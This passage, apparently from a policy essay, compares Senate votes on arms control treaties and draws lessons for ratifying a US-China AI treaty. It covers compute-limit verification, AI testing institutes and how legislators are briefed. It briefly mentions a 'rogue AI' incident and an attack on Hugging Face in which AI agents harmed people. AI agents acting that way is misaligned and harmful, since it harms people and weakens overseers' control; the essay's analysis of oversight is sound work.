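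| | Limited test ban, 1963 | Chemical weapons, 1997 | Complete test ban, 1999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vote | 80 to 19 | 74 to 26 | 48 to 51 |
| Compared with two thirds | 14 above | 7 above | 18 below |
| Main technical doubts | a permanent Soviet lead | undetected cheating, loss of trade secrets | reliability of old weapons, small hidden tests |
| Technical or military supporters | Joint Chiefs, one of two main laboratory directors | chemical industry | chairman of the Joint Chiefs, physicists |
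| Concessions | more underground testing, strong laboratories | 28 conditions, reorganised agencies | safeguards offered, no wider bargain |
| Senate Republican leader | in favour | in favour, after wavering | against |

The last two votes are the most useful comparison, because Republicans held 55 seats both times and most of the senators were the same. Twenty-nine Republicans voted for the chemical weapons treaty in 1997, but only four voted for the test ban two and a half years later. The number of seats each party held can't explain this difference.

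Parachini (1997), in *U.S. Senate Ratification of the CWC*, saw the CWC vote as proof that the parties could cooperate, and looked to it for lessons about the test ban. But the CWC had advantages that the test ban lacked. A Republican president had negotiated it, an industry wanted it, and its opponents had won changes to the terms. Relations between Clinton and the Republicans were also much worse by the time of the test ban vote, because the House had impeached him in December 1998. These differences make it impossible to say how much the weaker technical case for the test ban mattered.

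### Two reports that changed no votes

The National Academies, which advise the American government on science, later examined the senators' doubts. In 2002 one of their committees concluded that the United States could maintain confidence in its weapons without testing, as long as it paid for the necessary work. It also found that a country would have great difficulty hiding any test above one or two kilotons, even by muffling the explosion. A second committee reached similar conclusions in 2012, by which time the laboratories had ten more years of experience and monitors had better equipment.

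The reports gave senators better evidence than they had in 1999, but the Senate didn't vote again. In 2002 President George W. Bush opposed the treaty, so he had no reason to ask for a vote. President Obama supported it, but in 2012 Democrats and their allies held 53 seats, so he needed 14 Republican votes. Winning those votes could be expensive. To win approval for a nuclear arms treaty with Russia in December 2010, his administration had planned to spend about $85 billion over ten years on the nuclear weapons complex.

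The reports also did not answer the strongest political objections. Both committees made their reassurance conditional on steady funding, which a sceptical senator might not expect future Congresses to provide. A senator who wanted to design new kinds of weapons would still have wanted the option to test them. American approval alone would not have brought the treaty into force, because other countries, including China, also had to ratify it.

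The United States had voluntarily stopped testing nuclear weapons in 1992, which created another problem for the treaty's supporters. The better the laboratories managed without tests, the safer a permanent ban looked, but also the less urgent, because the country was already doing most of what the treaty would require.

Some senators may have learned from the reports even though there was no second vote. If the reports had persuaded ten of the 51 senators who voted no in 1999, supporters would have had 58 votes, still eight short of two thirds of the 99 voting. A president who counted votes in advance would not have sought a second vote, and nobody outside the Senate would have seen any change.

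### What information did, and what payments and endorsements did

The Senate approved the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1997 after new concessions but little new evidence. It still has not approved the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, despite new evidence in 2002 and 2012, and no new bargain accompanied that evidence. This suggests that evidence alone was not enough, and that concessions could win the final votes without more of it. Earlier evidence may still have mattered. If the chemical industry had not tested the inspections, it might have opposed the convention, and it might have been pointless for Clinton to bargain for the remaining votes.

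Technical information probably had its greatest influence on the treaties' terms. In 1963, doubts about detecting underground tests led to a narrower treaty, and chemical companies later helped write inspection rules they could accept. By the time senators voted, the text already reflected most of what the experts knew. On the remaining questions, experts disagreed or could offer only probabilities, so senators relied on military chiefs, industry and party leaders.

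Side payments are also limited. In the model by Mansfield and colleagues, a government will not give reluctant veto players more than it gains from the agreement. Suppose an agreement is worth 10 to a president, and two senators each want concessions that would reduce that gain by 4. The president can satisfy both and still come out 2 ahead. A third such senator would bring the total concessions to 12, and the deal would fail. Evidence that made the agreement more valuable to the president or eased the senators' worries could save the deal, even if it didn't settle the argument between experts.

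Some concessions don't fit neatly into either category. Better detection of foreign tests, one of the safeguards of 1963, gave the military more money and future senators better information. A condition requiring regular compliance reports does the same. Supporters of an AI treaty could use such conditions to win over a doubtful senator who would still want to know in five years whether the treaty was working.

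### Which AI commitments would need a vote

The American and Chinese governments held their first formal talks on AI risk in Geneva in May 2024. That November, President Biden and President Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither country's legislature had to approve this. Governments can generally also exchange information or set up a channel for reporting accidents without legislative approval. Domestic players get a formal say mainly when a promise binds private companies or requires a change in the law.

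| Proposed commitment | Likely approval in the United States | Technical question a veto player would ask |
|---|---|---|
| Human control over nuclear weapons | the president alone | Could anyone check it? |
| Reporting serious AI incidents to each other | the president, plus a statute if companies must supply the reports | Would a report reveal weaknesses to a rival? |
| Testing frontier systems before release | a statute | Do the tests find dangerous abilities? |
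| Limiting the largest training runs, with inspections | a treaty or an act of Congress | Could a rival hide a data centre? |
| Banning superintelligence | a treaty or an act of Congress | How would inspectors recognise it in time? |

The commitments that would do most to slow a dangerous race are also the most likely to need approval from Congress. In the Senate that took office in January 2025, Democrats and their allies held 47 seats, so a treaty needed 20 Republican votes even if all 47 supported it. Republican support for arms control was well above 20 votes in 1997 and well below it in 1999, in much the same Senate.

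Countries have already negotiated one binding agreement on AI, and domestic objections influenced its terms. The Council of Europe, an international organisation separate from the EU, opened a convention on AI and human rights for signature in September 2024. Governments can exclude activities that protect their national security, and they have some choice over how to apply the rules to private companies. Elsig and Allee found the same pattern in trade. A US-China treaty with the same national security exemption could win the support of defence ministries but leave out many of the systems that most worry the other side.

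### Who could block an agreement in China

China would score at or near zero on the index that Mansfield and colleagues used, because no other branch of its government can overrule the leadership. But they point out that even a dictator may need the support of the army or the ruling party. An index based on formal institutions can't measure that kind of influence.

Even Xi, who leads the Communist Party and chairs the commission that commands the armed forces, would depend on organisations that could argue against an AI treaty or carry it out badly. The People's Liberation Army might object to limits on military AI. The Ministry of State Security might resist foreign inspectors in data centres, and the industry ministry could warn that limits on computing power would hold Chinese companies back. The Cyberspace Administration already reviews AI services that companies offer to the public,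 so it might accept testing and reporting requirements more readily, and might welcome the extra authority.

Outsiders can seldom tell whether such an organisation has blocked an agreement. China ratified the chemical weapons treaty in April 1997, in the same week as the United States, and accepted international inspections. It signed the comprehensive nuclear test ban in 1996 but, like the United States, has not ratified it. The army may have resisted, or the leadership may have been waiting for the United States to ratify first. If each country waits for the other, a single reluctant player in either can hold up both.

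This also affects whom information can reach. An American campaigner can meet senators but has no comparable access to the Chinese army or security ministry. Chinese scientists and officials would probably have to make the case themselves. If they did, foreigners might learn of it only when China's negotiating position changed.

### Why verification could decide the vote

Doubts about cheating arose in all three Senate debates, and they are likely to be harder to settle for AI. A nuclear explosion sends out shock waves and, if it happens in the atmosphere, leaves radioactive debris. Training an AI system produces no comparable signal. A large data centre is hard to hide because it needs so much electricity and cooling, but an inspector who finds one still has to work out what its chips are doing.

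The Joint Chiefs' second condition is a more practical standard than perfect detection. They asked whether successful cheating would seriously affect the military balance, so they could accept that some small tests might go unnoticed. For AI, the equivalent question is how powerful a system a country could train on the chips it could hide.

Suppose a treaty bans training runs above 10^26 operations, and each chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second. The table shows how long hidden data centres of different sizes would take to reach the limit.

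| Hidden chips | Time to reach 10^26 operations |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | about 8 years |
| 10,000 | about 9.5 months |
| 100,000 | about 29 days |

Evidence about what inspectors can find could decide a vote even among senators who already agree about the danger. If inspectors could reliably find any site with more than 1,000 chips, a senator might decide that cheating at a single site was too slow to matter, but would have good reason to vote no if inspectors could miss a site with 10,000. A rival might also link several small sites together, so inspectors would need records of where chips had gone as well as visits to buildings.

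Companies could help produce this evidence before any treaty exists, as chemical companies did. A trial inspection at an American data centre could show whether inspectors can confirm the size of a training run without seeing the model or customers' data. But it wouldn't show whether inspectors could find a secret site in China. If the trial exposed trade secrets, it would also give the treaty's opponents a strong argument.

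Technical progress would also make an agreed limit less effective over time. If better methods cut the computing needed for a given ability to a third each year, after two years the hidden site with 10,000 chips could train a system as capable as the old 10^26 one in about a month. Governments would have to lower the limit, and each change could require the consent of every veto player again. The ozone agreement avoided some of this by letting governments tighten existing limits without ratifying them again. An AI treaty could do the same, but senators would be giving up their veto over later changes, which could make the first vote harder to win.

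## Who should inform veto players, and whether in public

In the Senate's debates on nuclear tests and chemical weapons, most senators couldn't check the technical claims themselves and had to decide whom to believe. Legislators face the same problem with AI. They hear from campaigners, AI companies, government bodies that test AI systems, their own legislature's advisers and international panels of scientists. None of these combines good access to the evidence with independence and the trust of both parties. People also disagree about whether legislators should hear the evidence in private or on the public record.

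### Five sources of advice

| Source | Access to evidence | Independence | Trust across parties | Reach to players who can block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advocates | mostly published material | free of the industry but committed to a policy | depends on who invites legislators | good with ordinary legislators, poor with ministers |
| AI companies | the best | poor | politicians on left and right suspect their motives | very good with ministers |
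| Government testers | tests of companies' systems, often by agreement | separate from companies but part of the executive | depends on who governs | good with ministers, indirect with legislators |
| A legislature's own advisers | published material and what committees can obtain | good if both parties control them | potentially the best | good with committees, poor with presidents |
| International panels | mostly published research | not tied to one government | weaker among people who distrust foreign bodies | several countries at once, but few personal meetings |

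A source's independence affects how much a legislator should learn from its reports. Suppose a legislator thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that a new system is dangerous. The next table uses invented rates to show how a warning, or the lack of one, should change that estimate.

| Source | Warns about dangerous systems | Warns about safe systems | Estimate after a warning | Estimate after no warning |
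|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent tester | 90% | 10% | 69% | 3% |
| Advocate who warns about almost everything | 90% | 80% | 22% | 11% |
| Company that seldom warns | 30% | 1% | 88% | 15% |

The company rarely gives warnings, so a warning from it is the most persuasive, but its silence is not very reassuring. A legislator who wants to know when a system is safe therefore needs to hear from the tester.

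Several company heads did give warnings in September 2026, and PBS News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) describes the political resistance they met in Washington. Some listeners doubted the companies' motives. Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump, said "we can never trust what an oligarch says", according to The Straits Times' *Sanders, Bannon warn of AI dangers in rare left-right alignment*. If the legislator in the example thought the company would also warn about 20 per cent of safe systems, perhaps to advertise the systems' power, its warning would raise the estimate only to 27 per cent.

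Bannon was speaking at a conference run by the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, where Senator Bernie Sanders also attacked the industry's "oligarchs". The group had brought together two people from opposite ends of American politics who both thought AI was dangerous. But Sanders wanted a treaty with China to pause advanced AI, while Bannon wanted to cut China off from American chips, laboratories and capital. President Trump, whose consent a treaty would need, has called such warnings a "hoax".

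### Government testers and an international panel

Britain and the United States announced government institutes for testing advanced AI in November 2023. Araujo, Fort and Guest (2024), in *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes*, describe them as technical bodies with no regulatory powers. At the time, the British institute had about £100 million and dozens of researchers, while the American one had $10 million and about a dozen staff. The British institute is now called the AI Security Institute, and the American one is now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

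The institutes can test systems that most scientists can't examine, but they have depended on companies' goodwill for access. Araujo and colleagues report criticism that this closeness to companies might affect the institutes' impartiality. A law that required companies to give testers access, as the SAFE AI Act would, could reduce that dependence.

AI safety institutes also work for the executive. Advising legislators is not among the main functions that Araujo and colleagues list for them, which are research, standards, and cooperation with other countries and industry. A government can answer calls for a law by pointing to its own safety research, as a British minister did in the House of Lords in January 2026. There is little public evidence that the institutes' tests have changed any legislator's vote.

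Legislators have responded more visibly to an evaluator outside government. Chris Painter is president of METR, a nonprofit that works with AI companies to study their systems. On 30 September 2026, he told a Senate subcommittee that companies and the government should publish more about AI capabilities, safeguards and incidents. Krishnan (2026), in *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident*, reports that several senators supported his request, but the hearing ended without agreement on what to do next. Senator Josh Hawley, who chaired the hearing, wanted a different remedy, which was to make developers liable for harm.

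The International AI Safety Report is the closest thing governments have to a shared scientific assessment of AI. They commissioned it after a 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in Britain, and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs it. About 100 experts contributed to the first full edition in January 2025, and a second followed in February 2026. About 30 countries, the United Nations, the European Union and the OECD (a group of mostly rich countries) nominated people to advise the writers. The report summarises research on what AI can do, its risks and possible safeguards, but does not recommend policies.

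Veto players in different countries can read the same assessment, which should help them agree on how bad the lack of a treaty would be. However, a panel that relies mainly on published research will know less about the newest systems than the companies do, and a yearly report can soon be out of date. As with the testing institutes, there is little public evidence that the assessment has changed votes. The Chinese scholar Xue Lan told an American audience in April 2026 that international efforts on AI remained "fragmented", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Sanders Convenes Chinese and American Computer Scientists to Warn of Threat* (2026). He blamed tension between the United States and China, as well as uncertainty about the risks. An expert panel can reduce that uncertainty but can do little about the tension.

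### Congress's own technology advisers

The US Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) in 1972 to study new technology and kept it for more than twenty years. According to Kunkle (1995), in *New Challenge or the Past Revisited?*, Congress mainly wanted advice that didn't come from the executive branch. The Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment* quotes a senator who complained in 1963 that committees depended on "the very scientists who will spend the money" if Congress approved a project. Legislators who rely on AI companies to explain AI have much the same problem.

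The chair of any congressional committee could request a study from the Office of Technology Assessment, alone or on behalf of the senior minority member or a majority of the committee. A board of six senators and six representatives, split equally between the parties, set the office's policies and could also start studies. The staff, which Congress capped at 143 in the office's last decade, drew on many outside contractors. Physics Today's *The dream of a more science savvy Congress refuses to die* reports that other experts reviewed each assessment and that each set out several policy options; the office did not recommend any of them.

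The Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) then gave the finished report to Congress and the public at the same time, according to The Scientist's *Can the Office of Technology Assessment Be Privatized*. The Congressional Research Service, which also advises Congress, does not have to share its answer with anyone but the member who asked, according to *Office of Technology Assessment (OTA)*, a fact sheet from the Center for Study of Responsive Law, an advocacy group. Members therefore knew that their colleagues had the same facts when OTA issued a report, which matters if legislators are afraid to speak first.

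In 1995 a new Republican majority defunded the OTA. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Fact Sheet* links this to a pledge to cut legislative branch staff. The main argument against the office was that other bodies already did its work or could take it over. Critics also complained that its reports were slow, costly and sometimes biased, and that it served only a few members. But its budget was only about $21 million, and it had Republican admirers, including Houghton, whose *In Memoriam* (1995) praised its objective and thorough analysis.

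The way Congress requested studies may have made the office vulnerable. Democrats had controlled the House since 1955, so every House committee chair who had asked for a study was a Democrat. Even if the reports were impartial, House Republicans had much less say in the choice of subjects. An AI office might survive a change of majority more easily if the minority could also order studies.

Nobody has measured the OTA's effect on votes with an experiment like Zelizer's, which randomly assigned a staffer's briefings. The Scientist claims only that OTA reports occasionally had a clear, identifiable impact in Congress. The Congressional Research Service reports that OTA studies helped shape laws on energy, health and other subjects, but the studies may only have improved bills that would have passed anyway. Because the OTA released its reports to everyone at once, researchers can't compare members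 who received a report with members who didn't. Comparing votes before and after the OTA closed in 1995 wouldn't work either, because control of Congress changed that year.

Other bodies replaced only part of the OTA's work. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress, did not begin technology assessments until seven years after the OTA closed, according to the Bipartisan Policy Center's *Congress Needs the Office of Technology Assessment*. The GAO produced 16 from 2002 to 2019, about one a year. The OTA had averaged more than 30 publications a year, though many were shorter papers.

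The law that created the OTA is still in force, so Congress could revive the office by funding it and appointing a new board. In 2019 the House voted to give it $6 million, but the final spending law left the money out. Slow reports would be a bigger problem for AI than for most of the subjects the office covered. A study of current AI systems might be out of date by the time it was published, while one on how inspectors could find hidden data centres would probably be useful for longer.

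### The case for closed sessions

Closed sessions let legislators admit what they don't know. A senator may not want reporters or a future election opponent to hear them ask what a language model is. Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, organised three AI briefings for all senators and nine AI Insight Forums in 2023, all behind closed doors. Raw Story's *Clueless Capitol Hill jolted as latest tech development deemed too dangerous* says he did so because senators were far behind on the subject.

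Experts and officials can also speak more freely in private. At least one of Schumer's briefings was classified, according to NewsNation's *US Congress has briefing to discuss risks, benefits of AI*, so officials could discuss intelligence they couldn't share in public. A company could likewise privately describe a weakness in its system that it hasn't yet fixed.

However, a House roundtable on 16 April 2026 suggests that legislators don't always need secrecy to ask basic questions. A subcommittee of the House Oversight Committee met AI executives, academics and people who use AI in large companies. *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026), a news report reproduced by the Office of Rep. Dave Min, describes what eight named members said, four from each party. Eli Crane, a Republican, asked whether the AI race "might be simultaneously engineering our own destruction". Another Republican,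 Eric Burlison, asked what congressional districts should do to attract AI companies.

The informal format may have helped, since members were discussing the issue instead of questioning a witness at a hearing. They also heard different answers, including from Robert Atkinson, the founder of a technology think tank, who said that he didn't think AI would kill everyone but that the government should seriously fund safety research. The report shows Republicans and Democrats discussing AI's dangers where reporters could quote them, but it doesn't show whether anyone changed their mind.

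### What closed sessions cost

Merve Hickok and Marc Rotenberg, of the Center for AI and Digital Policy, objected to Schumer's closed meetings in 2023. After the 2026 elections, they renewed their criticism in *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI* (2026), arguing that the meetings gave technology executives extraordinary access to senators. The public couldn't check what the executives claimed, and the Senate never released a comprehensive record. The resulting report emphasised new funding for AI and contained little about rules. Hickok and Rotenberg want the next majority leader to hold public hearings with workers, teachers, parents and independent scientists, and to set a timetable for legislation.

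Hickok and Rotenberg also blame the secrecy for the failure of several AI bills, arguing that without public hearings voters had little idea why Congress needed to act. Schumer blamed Republicans for leaving the negotiations. Hickok and Rotenberg's own figures suggest that public pressure can grow without open forums, since the share of Americans who were more concerned than excited about AI rose from 37 per cent in 2021 to 52 per cent in June 2026. Open hearings might have directed that concern towards particular bills, but the public hearing in September 2026 produced no agreement either. Hickok and Rotenberg's complaints about unequal access and the missing record are more convincing, because they don't depend on why the bills failed.

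Sanders's private briefing on 16 September 2026 avoided one of these problems because no AI company was due to speak. Stan (2026), in *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers*, lists three speakers for the one-hour meeting: the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton, Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, and Ajeya Cotra, who had investigated the attack on Hugging Face. But two of the three were well-known critics of AI development, so a sceptical senator could find this list just as one-sided.

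Sanders invited both parties, but John Kennedy was the only Republican who came, according to SBS News' *'AI 대부' 힌턴 "안전장치 안 만들면 아마 1년 내 통제력 상실* (2026), a Korean report based on NBC's coverage. Even if the briefing had convinced Kennedy and all 47 Democrats and independents, an AI bill would have been 12 votes short of the 60 needed to end debate. Kennedy had already proposed his kill-switch bill, and Rand Paul, the Republican who blocked its quick passage, missed the briefing.

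Having Sanders as host may have put Republicans off. He had announced the day before that he would propose a ban on superintelligence, so attending could have looked like a step towards supporting the ban. Republicans had readily taken part in the April roundtable, which a Republican-controlled committee organised. An invitation from a trusted Republican might have done more than better speakers to reach the senators who could block a bill.

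The effect of the September briefing is also hard to judge. Officials took no minutes and no one testified under oath, according to HuffPost Greece's *Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη* (2026), so the public knows only what participants chose to tell reporters. Hinton said afterwards that Congress had "maybe a year" to act (NDTV Profit, *'Godfather of AI’ Geoffrey Hinton Warns Congress To Act*, 2026). Tegmark told Fox that lawmakers were taking the risks more seriously (Cirrone, *MIT professor says AI risks are uniting Bernie Sanders, Steve Bannon*, 2026), but he helped give the briefing, and there is no record of what the audience believed beforehand.

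Classified briefings can make such accounts even harder to check. After a Pentagon official briefed senators on defence strategy in 2026, one Republican said the official had been evasive and another said he had answered every question, according to Boston 25 News' *Senators from both parties voice criticism about Pentagon briefing*. The committee's chairman refused to discuss the briefing, and outsiders could not tell which senator was right.

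Secrecy can also stop a legislator from acting on what they learn. After a classified briefing on the war with Iran, Senator Jacky Rosen said, "I have to think about what I can and can't say" (Mountain Media News' *Briefing on Trump’s Iran war angers US Senate Dems*). If secret evidence convinces a senator that an AI system is dangerous, the senator may be unable to explain to voters why they voted for strict rules. In terms of the five steps, the briefing would have changed the senator's belief but made it harder to take a public position.

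### Deciding who may see what

Some evidence would help attackers or rivals if it became public. A criminal could copy the methods that evaluators use to test whether an AI system can help with a cyberattack. A rival developer can sometimes learn from a result alone which line of research is worth pursuing.

In *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share*, Thurnherr (2025) proposes three tiers for sharing information among national testing institutes. She asks whether the information is commercially sensitive and whether a leak could make AI systems more capable or easier to misuse. The right-hand column of the table shows how a legislature could apply the same tiers.

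| Tier | Thurnherr's examples | Who could see it in a legislature |
|---|---|---|
| Share by default | testing standards, definitions of an AI incident | everyone, including the public |
| Decide case by case | results after a system's release, risk forecasts, detailed test methods | findings in public, sensitive methods in closed session |
| Withhold from the wider network | results before release, company secrets, detailed reports of cyberattacks on developers | a few members and staff from both parties, with security clearance |

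The more people receive the information, the more likely it is to leak. If each recipient has a 1 per cent chance of leaking it in a year, independently of the others, the chance of a leak that year is about 10 per cent with ten recipients and 63 per cent with 100. Briefing all 535 members of Congress would make a leak almost certain.

A testing institute can also lose its sources after a leak. Thurnherr warns that companies may stop sharing information with an institute that passes it on too freely, unless the law compels them to. Mandatory reporting would therefore let the institute tell legislators more without losing access to company information.

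Most legislators can't check a finding if the method behind it is secret. They have to take the tester's word, which brings back the problem of cheap talk. The few members cleared to read the full evidence could announce whether the public summary was fair. If cleared members of both parties agreed that it was, their statement would act as an endorsement for colleagues who hadn't seen the details. The cleared members would need their own technical staff to judge a test properly.

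Delaying publication can also resolve some conflicts between secrecy and openness. After an incident like the attack on Hugging Face, a company could immediately publish what its agents had done and whom they had harmed, which would meet much of Painter's request. It could wait to publish the security flaw until engineers had fixed it.

Somebody still has to decide what counts as sensitive. A company could use the label to hide embarrassing results, and a government could use it to hide evidence for a law it opposed. The Congressional Research Service notes that the OTA's founding law let its bipartisan board withhold some findings from the public. A similar board for AI could publish by default and require a majority vote to keep anything secret. If the board had six members from each party, at least one Republican and one Democrat would have to agree to withhold a result.
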